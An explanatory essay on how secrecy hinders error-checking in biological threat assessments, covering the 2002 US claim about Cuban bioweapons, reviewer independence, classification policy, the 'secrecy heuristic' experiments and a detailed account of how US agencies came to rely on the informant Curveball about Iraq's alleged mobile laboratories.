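# Secrecy and error-checking in biological threat assessment

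## Threat assessments, secrecy and how errors are normally caught

A biological threat assessment is a judgement of who could cause biological harm, by what means, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Governments rely on these assessments to decide which vaccines to buy, which countries to accuse of breaking a treaty and, occasionally, whether to go to war. Much of the evidence behind them is secret, often for good reason, since a full account could expose an informant or help an attacker. Secrecy also hinders error-checking, meaning any process that lets someone other than the author find a mistake and get it corrected. A dispute over Cuba in the early 2000s is a small example.

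In March 2002 Carl Ford, who headed the intelligence bureau of the US State Department, told a Senate committee that Cuba had "at least a limited developmental offensive biological warfare research and developmental effort". John Bolton, the department's under secretary for arms control, made nearly the same charge in a speech that May, without the word "developmental". Senators called a hearing in June to ask about the evidence for the claim, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Cuba's Pursuit of Biological Weapons* (2002). Ford told them he had "a sound basis" for the judgement and offered to discuss the evidence in a closed session or leave a classified statement.

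In public he could offer only a distinction between an "effort", which Cuba had, and a "program", a term his bureau reserved for something on the Soviet model, with test sites and weapons production. Senator Lincoln Chafee replied that the two seemed the same to him. A listener without a security clearance could not settle the point. The Arms Control Association's *Bolton Hearings Highlight Internal Differences on Cuba's Biological Weapons* reports that Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, argued in a television interview that a tour of Cuban laboratories would prove little because weapons work was so easy to conceal.

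According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Names Alleged Treaty Violators*, State Department policymakers still believed by 2005 that Cuba had a limited biological weapons effort, while the intelligence agencies, working from the same reporting, held unanimously that it was unclear whether Cuba had one or ever had. Bolton later acknowledged that some of the reporting came from sources of "questionable access, reliability, and motivation". The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2011) stated that information through the end of 2010 did not indicate any Cuban activity prohibited by the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, but it did not explain what had become of the earlier evidence. None of these statements amounts to ground truth, meaning what inspection, documents or testimony later show to have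 been the case, so Ford's 2002 judgement may have been right at the time.

### What an assessment contains

Most assessments cover four factors. Intent is whether a government, group or person wants to cause harm, and capability is whether they have the people, materials and equipment to do it. Likelihood is the chance that they try and succeed within a given period. Consequence is the harm that would result, chiefly deaths and illness but also economic damage.

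Capability and intent are easy to confuse in biology because the same laboratories can serve both medicine and weapons. Cuba made a meningitis vaccine that doctors used in Chafee's state of Rhode Island, and Ford told him that a country able to do such work could also develop at least a limited weapons capability. By that standard, a great many countries would count as threats. In 1998 the Defense Intelligence Agency had claimed only capability, writing that Cuba's facilities "could support" an offensive programme, according to NTI, a non-profit group that studies weapons of mass destruction. Showing that a country has such a programme takes evidence of what people are doing and why, which agencies tend to guard most closely.

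Agencies use different vocabulary. FEMA's *Definitions* treat risk as the potential for an unwanted outcome, which depends on its likelihood and consequences, and threat as anyone or anything that could do harm. Other agencies count both natural outbreaks and deliberate attacks as threats.

Analysts who quantify these risks often multiply their estimates. Suppose a group has a 1 in 50 chance of attempting an attack in a given year and a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding if it tries, and that success would kill 1,000 people. The expected toll is 1/50 × 1/20 × 1,000, or one death a year. If the group's real chance of success is 1 in 2, the true figure is ten deaths a year, and a reader who sees only the final number cannot tell which input was wrong. Complexity, like secrecy, can hide such a mistake. In the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to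 Risk Analysis* (2010), outside reviewers examined six of the department's methods and criticized many of its models as too complex for risk managers to understand or validate easily.

### Who writes them

Intelligence agencies write the best-known assessments. An intelligence estimate is a formal written judgement about something hidden or still to come. The most authoritative kind is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), which the US agencies agree on together. The 1999 NIE covered Cuba, and Ford's bureau added a footnote insisting on the word "effort". The public usually sees only a sentence or two of an assessment. In 2025, for example, the State Department announced that North Korea has "a dedicated, national-level offensive" programme, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). Accused governments deny such charges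 and complain about the missing evidence. After the 2005 compliance report, Russia's foreign ministry objected that the US government had published no "concrete facts".

Biodefence programmes start from the agents themselves. GAO's *Biodefense* (2017), an audit for the US Congress, describes how five federal departments and agencies combine intelligence with laboratory research and computer modelling. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, used its Bioterrorism Risk Assessment to find agents that had a large effect on the estimated harm and very uncertain data, and had its laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland study those first. According to GAO's *National Preparedness*, the department also prepares assessments of single agents or classes of agents in plausible high-consequence scenarios. Health officials, who use these assessments to plan medicines, told the auditors that they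 wanted a larger role in preparing them.

Police investigators judge which groups might attack and, after an attack, who did it. They may never write down their reasoning in a form that others can examine. *Combating Terrorism*, a 1999 review for Congress, reports that the intelligence agencies had produced written estimates of the foreign terrorist threat, but FBI analysts had produced no formal written assessment of which agents domestic terrorists would probably choose.

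AI developers are the newest group to write biological threat assessments. They test for uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with other resources. Developers usually design the tests, interpret the results and decide how much to publish, though some bring in outside evaluators.

### How open science catches errors

In 2010 Felisa Wolfe-Simon and colleagues reported in the journal *Science* that a bacterium from a Californian lake could build arsenic into its DNA in place of phosphorus. Peer reviewers had approved the paper. Because it described its methods, Rosemary Redfield, a microbiologist in Vancouver, was able to criticize them on her blog within days. In 2012 two teams, one of them Redfield's, reported experiments showing that the same strain still needed phosphorus. Redfield's team could detect no arsenic in its purified DNA.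 *Science* retracted the paper in 2025, over the authors' objections.

Most of the ordinary checks appear in that story, along with their weaknesses. Peer reviewers, usually two or three specialists, read a manuscript before a journal accepts it. They are good at spotting missing controls and conclusions that the data don't support, but they rarely repeat an experiment and may accept a doctored table as genuine. Published methods and data let anyone else check the work, including people the editor would never have thought to ask, but this helps only if someone does so.

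Replication, or repeating the work, can expose a contaminated sample or a lucky result that readers of the paper would not notice. It is also slow and brings little credit, and a second team that copies a flawed method may repeat the error. Hostile critics have a motive to find errors, which friendly colleagues lack, but they can be wrong too, so their claims also need checking. Retraction, a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper, warns later readers but does not help those who have already relied on it. In the arsenic case, the journal retracted the paper nearly fifteen years after publishing it.

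The value of a check depends on its independence, meaning the degree to which the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the author's because their data, methods, training or incentives differ. Suppose an author and a reviewer each miss a certain kind of flaw one time in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it one time in 25. But if they miss it because they rely on the same faulty instrument or lying informant, both miss it one time in five, and the review adds reassurance without catching any of the flaws the author missed.

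In the Cuban case, Ford's and Bolton's statements matched because both drew on the same assessment. At the hearing, Senator George Allen stressed how closely they matched, as though each supported the other. Ford explained that the intelligence agencies had cleared a passage for Bolton to use in a speech, that Bolton had postponed the speech, and that Ford's staff had then copied the passage into Ford's testimony.

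### Kinds of withholding

Classification is a government's legal restriction of information to people with a security clearance, meaning those it has approved to see such material. It shuts out the public and most university biologists, but cleared experts can still read the information. In the United States, classification is meant to be the exception for science. James Petro's *Intelligence Support to the Life Science Community* cites a Reagan administration directive under which fundamental research stays unrestricted as far as possible and is classified where national security requires control. By contrast, the law treats nuclear weapons research as "born classified", even when a private person produces it without government money.

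A compartment is a further restriction on classified information that excludes even most people with security clearances. Petro quotes the biological weapons specialist Raymond Zilinskas as saying that scientists in compartmented research may exchange data only if they can establish that their colleagues need it. An expert who works for the government and holds a clearance may therefore never see the information she is best qualified to assess.

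Source protection can keep an analyst who reads a claim from learning who made it, how that person knew, or whether they were paid. This was part of the problem with the intelligence on Iraq's alleged mobile laboratories before the 2003 war. Source protection can also affect public reports. The U.S. Department of State warns that it may word its unclassified compliance findings to protect sensitive reporting, so an outside reader cannot know whether a cautious phrase reflects doubt or protects a source.

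Company confidentiality rests on contracts and trade-secret law. It excludes almost everyone who has not signed an agreement with the firm, and a security clearance alone does not give access. Company confidentiality has affected arms control as well as AI. When the Bush administration ended talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, one of its objections was that the proposals did too little to protect American companies from industrial espionage.

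Specialists also choose to keep hazardous details to themselves. Physicists studying nuclear fission stopped publishing before the United States entered the Second World War, for fear of helping Germany build a bomb, and something similar happens in biosecurity today. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed more than a dozen specialists for *Anonymous answers*. One had found it hard even to define the problem on entering the field, because colleagues would not articulate it. No law sets the limits of this secrecy. People gain access when an insider trusts them, and those left out have nobody to appeal to. Officials can be similarly reticent. Another specialist said that the government gives staff who screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences only some of the sequences it considers dangerous.

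### Four ways to be wrong

An assessment can fail in at least four ways. The examples that follow are invented.

- **Overestimate.** Satellite photographs show a guarded, windowless building beside a vaccine factory, and an agency reports a weapons plant. The building is a cold store.
- **Underestimate.** Police dismiss a small sect because none of its known members has scientific training. They have missed a recruit who spent ten years in a hospital laboratory.
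- **Misplaced confidence.** An office marks twenty judgements "almost certain" and twelve prove true. Its calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often such statements prove true, is poor, although each of the twelve looks like a success.
- **A right answer from bad evidence.** An informant makes up a visit to a secret laboratory. The country does have a weapons programme, in another city, and he knows nothing about it. When inspectors find the programme the agency trusts him more, and his next story is false as well.

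Some of these errors are easier to detect than others. Inspectors who find nothing can expose an overestimate, while an underestimate may stay hidden until there is an attack. Poor calibration shows up only across many judgements, so someone has to record how each one turned out. The last error can go unnoticed even after the facts are known, because events seem to confirm the assessment, and only a reader with access to the underlying evidence can find it. The 2002 judgement on Cuba may contain any of the four errors or none, and it is impossible to tell without seeing the evidence behind it.

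### Why some details should stay secret

Governments still have good reasons to keep some information secret. Instructions for making a weapon would help an attacker far more than they would help a critic. One specialist who spoke to 80,000 Hours wanted open discussion of threats but no recipes, and would withhold the genetic sequences of new potential pandemic pathogens now that DNA synthesis is more accessible. A second worried that merely drawing attention to a threat could be dangerous, and pointed out that in the early 1940s even the possibility of an atomic bomb was a closely guarded secret. Informants also need protection, since exposing them can get them killed and deter others from coming forward. Wrongly publishing information is also harder to correct than wrongly withholding it, because an agency can release information later but cannot take it back.

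Where to stop is harder. Petro thought controls on nuclear research had worked fairly well because the field was young and the expertise sat with a handful of people. The life sciences involve tens of thousands of researchers in many countries, and he warned that general federal restrictions could be "disastrous", partly because they would slow work on vaccines and treatments. He also recounts an earlier attempt to draw the line. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel, thinking of the Soviet Union and mostly of fields other than biology, advised against restricting any university research unless the technology met four conditions together:

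- it was developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application;
- it had identifiable direct military uses, or was dual-use and involved production techniques;
- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term;
- the United States was the only source of the information, or any other friendly source had controls of its own.

Much of biology would not meet the fourth condition, because a competent specialist can already find it in a library. Withholding such information does little to stop an attacker and still leaves critics with less to check.

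The information an attacker wants overlaps only partly with the information a checker wants. Ford said he was staying silent in open session to protect intelligence, and he did not claim to be withholding a dangerous technique. A sceptical biologist would have asked how many sources there were, what they had seen themselves, and whether any of them were repeating one another. Bolton's later remark about access and reliability suggests that those would have been good questions. Answering them in public may still endanger an informant, in which case someone with a clearance has to ask them.

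## Why secrecy should let errors survive, and the objections

If only people with security clearances can question an assessment, fewer people will question it, and its mistakes should last longer. Critics of government secrecy have argued this for decades. Set out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Judgements made from thin evidence often contain errors.
2. Whether anyone finds an error depends on how many people review the judgement, how much they know, how independent they are, and how free they are to look and to object.
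3. Secrecy reduces all four.
4. Checks inside the secret system do not make up the loss.
5. So more errors survive in a secret assessment than would survive if the same evidence and reasoning were open.

The historian Richard Gid Powers, quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review, put it more bluntly: "The mistakes, you see, were secret, so they were not open to correction." That goes too far, since insiders do correct one another. The premises support only the claim that more errors survive under secrecy, and some premises have much better evidence than others.

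### Errors in thin evidence

Some error is normal even in good research. Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, written largely for officials who classify nuclear research, cites a 1965 report by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which held that every study of nature "inevitably contains some errors and omissions" that other scientists then correct. An intelligence analyst usually has less evidence than a laboratory scientist. She cannot repeat the observation, she may have a single source, and the people she is studying may be trying to deceive her.

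One biosecurity specialist who spoke to 80,000 Hours said that a few people in the field had gained great influence through their knowledge of hazardous secrets. On subjects where the specialist could evaluate their reasoning, it contained too many errors to justify that much trust, so the specialist concluded that their secret threat models probably contained severe mistakes too. This is one person's impression, extrapolated from other subjects. A better test is to score old estimates against what turned out to be true, as studies of forecasting accuracy do.

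### How many reviewers, and how different

Suppose an assessment contains a flaw, and each reviewer, working independently, has a 20% chance of finding it. The chance that *n* reviewers all miss it is then 0.8ⁿ. At least one reviewer finds the flaw 49% of the time when there are three reviewers, and 99% of the time when there are twenty.

Now suppose that all twenty share a blind spot, perhaps because they trained in the same field or because they all read the same summary of an informant's story and never saw the original. If the blind spot hides the flaw from all of them in 40% of cases, and they do as well as before in the other 60%, they find it 0.6 × 0.99, or 59%, of the time.

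| Reviewers | Chance that at least one finds the flaw |
|---|---|
| 3 independent | 49% |
| 4 independent | 59% |
| 20 independent | 99% |
| 20 with a shared blind spot | 59% |
| 40 with a shared blind spot | 60% |
| 20 with a shared blind spot, plus 1 person without it | 67% |

Twenty reviewers with the blind spot do about as well as four without it. Adding twenty more with the blind spot improves the result by less than one percentage point, while adding one without it improves the result by about eight points, even if he is no more skilled than the others. The independence of reviewers can therefore matter more than their number. An agency with doubts about a vaccine factory may learn more from one engineer who has built such factories than from another team of its own analysts.

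The model ignores differences in reviewers' skill. Three independent specialists who each catch half of all flaws would together find this one 88% of the time, so a small, well-chosen cleared panel could do better than a larger group. The model also ignores differences in what reviewers can see. Even an able outsider who reads only a public summary has almost no chance of discovering that an informant lied. Twenty readers may each do less work than three would, because they assume somebody else has checked. And a flaw gets corrected only if the reviewer who finds it speaks up and the author listens.

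Reviewers also raise mistaken objections. If each reviewer has a 5% chance of faulting a sound judgement, at least one of three reviewers will do so 14% of the time, and at least one of twenty will do so 64% of the time.

This partly supports the worry that public debate adds noise. Many critics of a public assessment will know little biology, and others will have a stake in the answer, such as the accused government, a party that wants a war, or a company that sells vaccines. Analysts must spend time replying to them. Worse, analysts may adjust their judgements to avoid controversy, and a sound estimate may be dropped for a popular one. On this view, a closed process protects the analysis from politics.

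Politics also affects closed processes. The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, which Congress set up in the 1990s, observed in its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* that officials routinely leaked classified information to win policy disputes, which gave an advantage to "the least scrupulous players". Outsiders cannot check a selective leak against the material that stays classified.

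Secrecy can also leave a public falsehood uncorrected. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy claimed that the United States had fallen behind the Soviet Union in missiles. Quist recounts that intelligence from secret overflights suggested the opposite, but Richard Nixon, the incumbent party's candidate, could not reveal it. Kennedy won narrowly, and Quist says only that classification may have affected the result.

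The false-alarm problem gives an agency a reason to choose its reviewers and to have someone competent sort their objections, but much less reason to choose all the reviewers from inside the agency.

### What secrecy does to the pool of reviewers

The 1970 Task Force on Secrecy made an early and influential case that secrecy shrinks and weakens the pool of reviewers. The Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the US Department of Defense, set it up in 1969 under the physicist Frederick Seitz. Its nine members knew secret work well, and one of them, Edward Teller, had helped develop the hydrogen bomb. They warned that classifying technical information could easily do more harm than good "by stifling critical discussion and review" (Defense Science Board, 1970).

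The task force was especially wary of "special access" rules, the Pentagon's version of compartments, because they cut the number of competent people who could contribute to a project. The members examined one such case and concluded that the Pentagon should never have imposed the restriction. They also heard that laboratories doing highly classified work were finding it harder to recruit the best scientists. They thought the laboratories' isolation and limited accountability to other scientists were lowering the quality of the work. One member predicted that American weapons research would be little better than mediocre within a decade if the trend continued.

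They allowed for an exception during the Second World War, when most of the best American scientists and engineers worked full-time on classified defence research, so even a tightly restricted project could draw on a wide range of experts. Secrecy excludes little expertise when nearly everyone in a field works inside the secret system, but most biologists have always worked outside it.

Secrecy can also reduce independence, because people who hold a secret tend to share it with people like themselves. Another specialist interviewed by 80,000 Hours complained of a "faulty assumption" that a small group from very similar backgrounds could solve the field's problems behind closed doors. The twenty reviewers with a shared blind spot are such a group. Quist notes that compartments limit the freedom to look even between cleared colleagues in the same organisation.

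The task force also doubted that secrecy achieved much in return. It guessed that tightly controlled information would stay secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised the Pentagon not to count on vital information staying secret for more than one. It also suggested that classification may sometimes keep information from friends more effectively than from enemies.

Something like this happened with VENONA, the US Army project that decoded Soviet espionage messages. Moynihan recounts in *Chairman's Foreword* that the Army began sharing the results with the FBI in 1948, but the CIA did not hear of the project until 1952. Moscow had learned of it in 1948 from an American cipher clerk.

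The task force recommended that the Pentagon leave research and early development open and concentrate on protecting detailed designs and manufacturing techniques. It also recommended that anyone who classified a document have to justify the decision in writing and set an expiry date, usually one to five years ahead. The members thought these changes could reduce the volume of classified scientific and technical information by as much as 90%.

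That figure was a matter of opinion, and their examples concern progress more than error. They pointed out that American microwave electronics and computing pulled ahead after the government released wartime research in 1946, and that reactor research sped up after a similar decision in the 1950s. These fields might have flourished anyway, and fast progress in a field does not show how many mistakes its reports contain.

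Congress later created the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, chaired by Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a senator from New York. It reported in 1997 on secrecy across the whole government. The commission regarded secrecy as an unusual form of regulation because the public cannot see the rules or how far they extend. In its *Overview*, it argued that secrecy can damage judgement "by limiting the opportunity for input, review, and criticism". People who escape scrutiny can keep old beliefs that a critic would have challenged. The commission wanted that challenge to come while views were still forming. It also thought some officials liked secrecy because it gave them power and shielded them from outside scrutiny.

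The commission's main proposal was a classification law that would require officials to show a need for secrecy and weigh it against the public benefit of disclosure. If they had significant doubt, they would leave the information unclassified. Secrets would lapse after ten years unless the agency certified a continuing need, and after thirty unless it could show that release would do harm. The commission put the number of new classification decisions in 1995 at about 3.6 million. Twenty years after it reported, a witness who had testified to the commission told Congress that most of what it recommended had never happened, according to testimony published by Unredacted.

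The commission and the task force agreed that secrecy harms review, but the commission quoted the task force in support, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgments would be. Neither counted errors in secret and open work, and the commission said such harms were difficult, perhaps impossible, to measure precisely.

Secrecy reduces the number of reviewers, but it may also make some of them more candid. The commission took this possibility seriously and quoted a scholar who feared that officials forced to work in the open would voice "only safe and uncontroversial views" and settle on a policy too soon. War on the Rocks' *The Blessings of Secrecy* similarly argues that advisers are more willing to tell leaders unwelcome truths when they can do so privately. For example, an analyst who thinks the president's favourite informant is a liar will find it easier to say so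 in a memo than in a newspaper.

This is a real benefit, but it comes mostly from keeping a discussion private while it is under way. Scientific journals get a similar benefit by hiding the names of peer reviewers, and they still publish the paper. An agency could protect its drafts and internal arguments and later release the finished judgement, with as much of the evidence as its sources allow. Secrecy also doesn't help much if the analyst mainly fears her own superiors, who can read the classified memo. If the disagreements stay secret for good, nobody outside learns who dissented or whether the dissenters were right.

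### Internal checks and the pull of secret evidence

Agencies know they make mistakes and have their own remedies, including senior reviewers, rival teams and panels of cleared experts. The premise that these remedies do not make up for the checking lost to secrecy is the least well supported of the four. Quist argues that a classified report may reach only a few reviewers, none of them expert enough to review it rigorously, and that standards may slip over time as a result. He concludes that classified reports may contain more errors than open ones. He reasons from how science normally works and gives no count of errors in either kind of report.

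Defenders of the closed system can reply that insiders have better evidence. An intercepted call between two weapons scientists may settle a question that satellite photographs and journal articles cannot. Suppose an agency with such evidence starts out wrong in 20% of its assessments and its three reviewers catch about half of the errors, so it ends up wrong about 10% of the time. Outside analysts who use only public sources might start out wrong 60% of the time and, with twenty reviewers who share a blind spot, end up wrong 24% of the time. With those figures, a sensible minister would trust the agency over the outside analysts.

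The reply is a good reason to collect secret evidence, but it does not refute the argument, which compares the same evidence under open and closed review. If the agency in the example could show its evidence to twenty independent reviewers, it would be wrong less than 1% of the time. Often it cannot, because wider access would expose the source. The minister then has to decide how much to trust evidence that few people have checked, and she may trust it more simply because it is secret.

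In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) tested for that tendency in three experiments. The heuristic, or mental rule of thumb, is that secret information is good information. In the first experiment, people making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave more weight to information they believed was secret.

The second experiment used two real policy papers from 1995, one by the State Department and one by the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defence policy. The papers took opposite sides on whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The researchers told each participant that one paper, chosen at random, had been classified and that the other had always been public. They wrote in The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* that most participants thought the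 "classified" paper was more accurate and better reasoned, whichever one it was.

In the third experiment, everyone read the same 1978 National Security Council memo about selling jets to Taiwan. Those who believed it had been secret rated it as more useful, important and accurate than those who believed it had always been public. They also thought the council's decisions were wiser, which suggests that a secrecy label can discourage people from checking a decision for errors, as well as the document.

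The effect may be modest. In *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, Richey (2013) reports average quality ratings of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information on a scale from 1 to 11. The experiments also did not test whether people overlooked mistakes in the documents they rated. Richey thinks the effect probably extends to intelligence professionals. That is plausible, though people who read secret reports every day also see how poor some of them are.

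*Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) examined a related question in two survey experiments on disclosures by unnamed officials. Its author argues that such disclosures can raise support for military action because people infer from them that the policy is succeeding. The study is not a replication because it concerns support for the use of force rather than the quality of a document. A closer test of the danger to threat assessment would give working analysts a report with a planted error and vary only the label.

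Government shows signs of the same habit. According to a paper from National Intelligence University (2023), US intelligence agencies strongly prefer classified to openly available information, at times at the expense of accuracy. Moynihan's example is the Bay of Pigs. In the spring of 1960 the social scientist Lloyd Free surveyed 1,000 Cubans, found them very optimistic about the future, and reported that they were unlikely to abandon Fidel Castro. The results were public. US agencies received them, and the Cuban embassy sent for ten copies. A year later the United States backed a secretly planned invasion meant to set off a popular revolt, but no revolt came.

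Moynihan suspected that the survey would have had more influence if it had been classified. He may be right, but it is a guess. The planners could have had other reasons to discount a year-old poll, including doubts about how freely Cubans would answer a stranger's questions.

### When publication could help an attacker

One can accept the argument that secrecy lets errors survive and still oppose openness. Publishing an assessment might catch one more error but also teach a capable group something it did not know. Governments can often tolerate a mistaken estimate, whereas an epidemic could kill a great many people. Gorman, in *Biosecurity and Secrecy Policy*, warns that open research can let terrorists benefit from other people's work, and adds that several systems of classified research already coexist with open science. One specialist told 80,000 Hours that it was irritating when colleagues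 found a frightening paper and then wrote another explaining exactly how to misuse it.

This objection succeeds for methods. Although the 1970 task force disliked secrecy, it wanted to protect detailed designs and production techniques, and the Moynihan Commission included information that could aid terrorists in its list of what a government must guard. The objection is weaker against questions about sources, such as those a sceptic might have asked Ford about Cuba.

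Uncorrected mistakes can help attackers too. Another specialist told 80,000 Hours that stories of someone building a weapon in a garage in two months and killing a billion people are far more inspiring to a would-be attacker than the truth, which involves years of expensive work and a good chance of getting caught. On this view, an exaggerated threat assessment is a hazard, and a realistic correction might deter would-be attackers. That conflicts with the fear, raised in the same interviews, that any attention to a threat is dangerous, and neither side offered data.

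Weaknesses in a country's defences are a harder case, because the same facts would help both an attacker and the people who could fix the problem. The task force thought it essential to restrict information about major weaknesses in military systems, particularly until they were fixed, but said the restriction must not stop anyone from recognizing or fixing them. A specialist who had studied the laboratory synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, faced this choice and decided to publicize the risk, because governments were giving it too little attention and could adopt policies that would reduce it.

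Gorman has proposed a compromise between full publication and classification. Several experts would score the risk of a piece of research on a common scale, and high-risk data would go only to a select academy of researchers. Such an academy could be much larger and more expert than the usual group of cleared reviewers. Its independence would depend on who chose the members, and on whether those choosing were willing to admit people likely to disagree with them.

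## Evidence kept from cleared experts: Iraq's alleged mobile laboratories

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the American and British governments announced that Iraq was producing biological weapons. Both relied on informants whom hardly any of their own cleared experts could check. The American claim depended mainly on one man, who said that Iraq had put its production equipment on trucks.

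The Silberman-Robb Commission's *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of its report, describes in detail how the agencies came to believe him. President George W. Bush set up the commission after the invasion under Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former state governor. Its members could read every document the agencies had used to reach their judgements, and could compare those judgements with what an inspection team, the Iraq Survey Group, had since found in the country. The team concluded that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and it found no evidence of mobile laboratories.

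### From "could have" to "has"

In the late 1990s, American intelligence agencies thought that Iraq could have biological weapons. UN inspectors had left in 1998, and the agencies acknowledged that they had no reliable intelligence that Iraq had resumed production. But they had badly underestimated Iraq's programme before the 1991 Gulf War and were wary of doing so again.

Their view began to change in early 2000, when an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball started talking to a foreign intelligence service. He said that Iraq had several mobile production units and that one had started making biological agents as early as 1997. The foreign service questioned him and passed the results to Defense HUMINT, the part of the Defense Intelligence Agency that collects reports from human sources. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT sent almost 100 of his reports to the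 other American agencies.

Official statements became more certain over time. In December 2000 a special intelligence report said that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but cautioned that the agencies could not confirm this. In October 2001 the CIA's weapons analysis centre judged that Iraq was still producing at least three agents. By September 2002 George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, was telling Senate committees that "we know" Iraq could make agents in mobile units. The NIE of October 2002 stated with "high confidence" that Iraq "has" biological weapons.

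The evidence had not grown to match. The only new report on mobile facilities that the commission dates to the year before the NIE came from an informant whom the CIA and a foreign service had already judged a fabricator. The NIE also cited factories that could serve civilian or military purposes and old stockpiles that Iraq had never fully accounted for, but neither was a recent discovery. The cautious report of December 2000 had included the fact its readers most needed, that everything came from a single person.

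### One man described as several

The NIE attributed its judgement on mobile facilities to "multiple sensitive sources". There were four, and one of them, Curveball, had supplied about 97% of the reports on the subject. The other three had supplied one report each. One of these three was the known fabricator, and another took back his story after the war.

Readers of the NIE could not see this imbalance, and the commission found that many of the officials who negotiated its wording did not know how far the biological judgements relied on one source. The same problem affected CIA reporting more widely. To protect informants, the agency described them so vaguely that an analyst with five reports often could not tell whether they came from five people or one.

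Foreign agencies had the same difficulty on a larger scale. They exchanged reports without identifying the informants, so two services could each take the other's report as confirmation when both reports came from the same person. The commission gave this as one reason Western intelligence services had seemed to agree about Iraq.

The NIE also called Curveball a defector "deemed credible" by the intelligence agencies. The drafters apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have thought someone had vetted him. Technical plausibility was weak evidence that he was telling the truth, because a chemical engineer like him can describe plausible equipment without having seen it.

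### Who was supposed to check him

American officials asked several times to question Curveball themselves. The foreign service refused until 2004, claiming that he would not speak to Americans. It had also told them that he spoke no English. A US Defense Department officer working at the CIA met him once, in May 2000, to look for medical evidence that he had been present at a fatal laboratory accident. The results were inconclusive, but the officer noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and appeared to have a hangover.

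An agency can do a good deal to check an informant it cannot meet, and the CIA's operations directorate routinely tries, but Defense HUMINT did not. Its officials saw themselves as a "conduit" for the reports and thought that checking the source was the analysts' job. They believed that if the analysts accepted the information, that validated the source. But the analysts were judging whether mobile production was feasible and whether the story fitted other intelligence. They could not tell whether Curveball had held the job he described. After the war, his former supervisors told investigators that he had lost it in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began.

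Some evidence against Curveball's account was available before the war. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images of one alleged site showed a wall across the route that he said the trucks used. CIA analysts set this aside because it did not fit the rest of his account. They suggested that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. A CIA memorandum likewise treated the UN inspectors' failure to find any mobile units as a sign that the units were "well hidden".

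A numerical example shows what is wrong with that inference. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that the trucks exist, and that a search would find them half the time if they did. After one fruitless search, she should lower her estimate to 43%. If she instead thinks the trucks are so well hidden that no search could find them, she should stay at 60%. She should not become more confident in either case. Iraq had deceived inspectors in the past, so the analysts were right to consider deception. Their mistake was to dismiss the contrary evidence as deception without looking for evidence of the deception itself.

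### Doubts and dependence

By early 2001 the foreign service was describing Curveball as "out of control", and for a time it could not find him. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. CIA operations officers shared these warnings with the CIA's biological weapons analysts, but according to the commission, nobody shared them with analysts at other agencies.

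A blunter warning came that autumn, when the head of the CIA division that dealt with the foreign service asked one of its representatives over lunch whether Americans could question Curveball. By the division chief's account, the representative said that Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be making things up. He added that his service would officially deny all of this to avoid embarrassment. The division chief passed the remarks on but thought them "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence.

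Few officials knew both that Curveball might be lying and that the NIE depended on him, so few could see the danger.

| Who | Knew of the doubts? | Knew how far the NIE depended on him? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA division chief | Yes | Not until early 2003 |
| James Pavitt, head of CIA operations | Knew that he was difficult to handle | No, by his own account |
| Officials from other agencies who agreed the NIE | The CIA did not share its warnings | Not fully |
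| CIA biological weapons analysts | Yes | Yes |

The first three rows show what restricting information can do inside a secret system. The last row is evidence that secrecy was not the whole explanation, because the analysts who knew most defended him.

They did so at a heated meeting on 19 December 2002. An officer from the division argued that nobody had properly checked Curveball. She said his reports had improved over time, then tailed off once he had permission to stay in his new country. She added that the supposed confirmation showed only that he had been to certain places, and that he could have picked up other details from public sources. The CIA's analyst replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another informant. An aide to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, had called the meeting to settle the matter. The aide looked to the analyst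 for answers because she was the "master" of the case, which in effect let her decide a dispute about her own judgement.

On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim about mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council. He had spent days at the CIA trying to remove doubtful claims from his speech. The commission found no evidence that CIA leaders had told him about the doubts. The division chief recalled warning McLaughlin and Tenet. McLaughlin said the division chief had never told him Curveball might be a fabricator, and Tenet said he and the division chief had not discussed Curveball at all.

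### "It works"

The day after the December meeting, McLaughlin's aide wrote a memorandum listing the reasons to trust Curveball. One of them read: "Confirmation/replication of the described design by U.S. contractors (it works)". A reader would think somebody had built a copy of the Iraqi equipment and run it successfully. The commission quoted the line in its report without explaining it.

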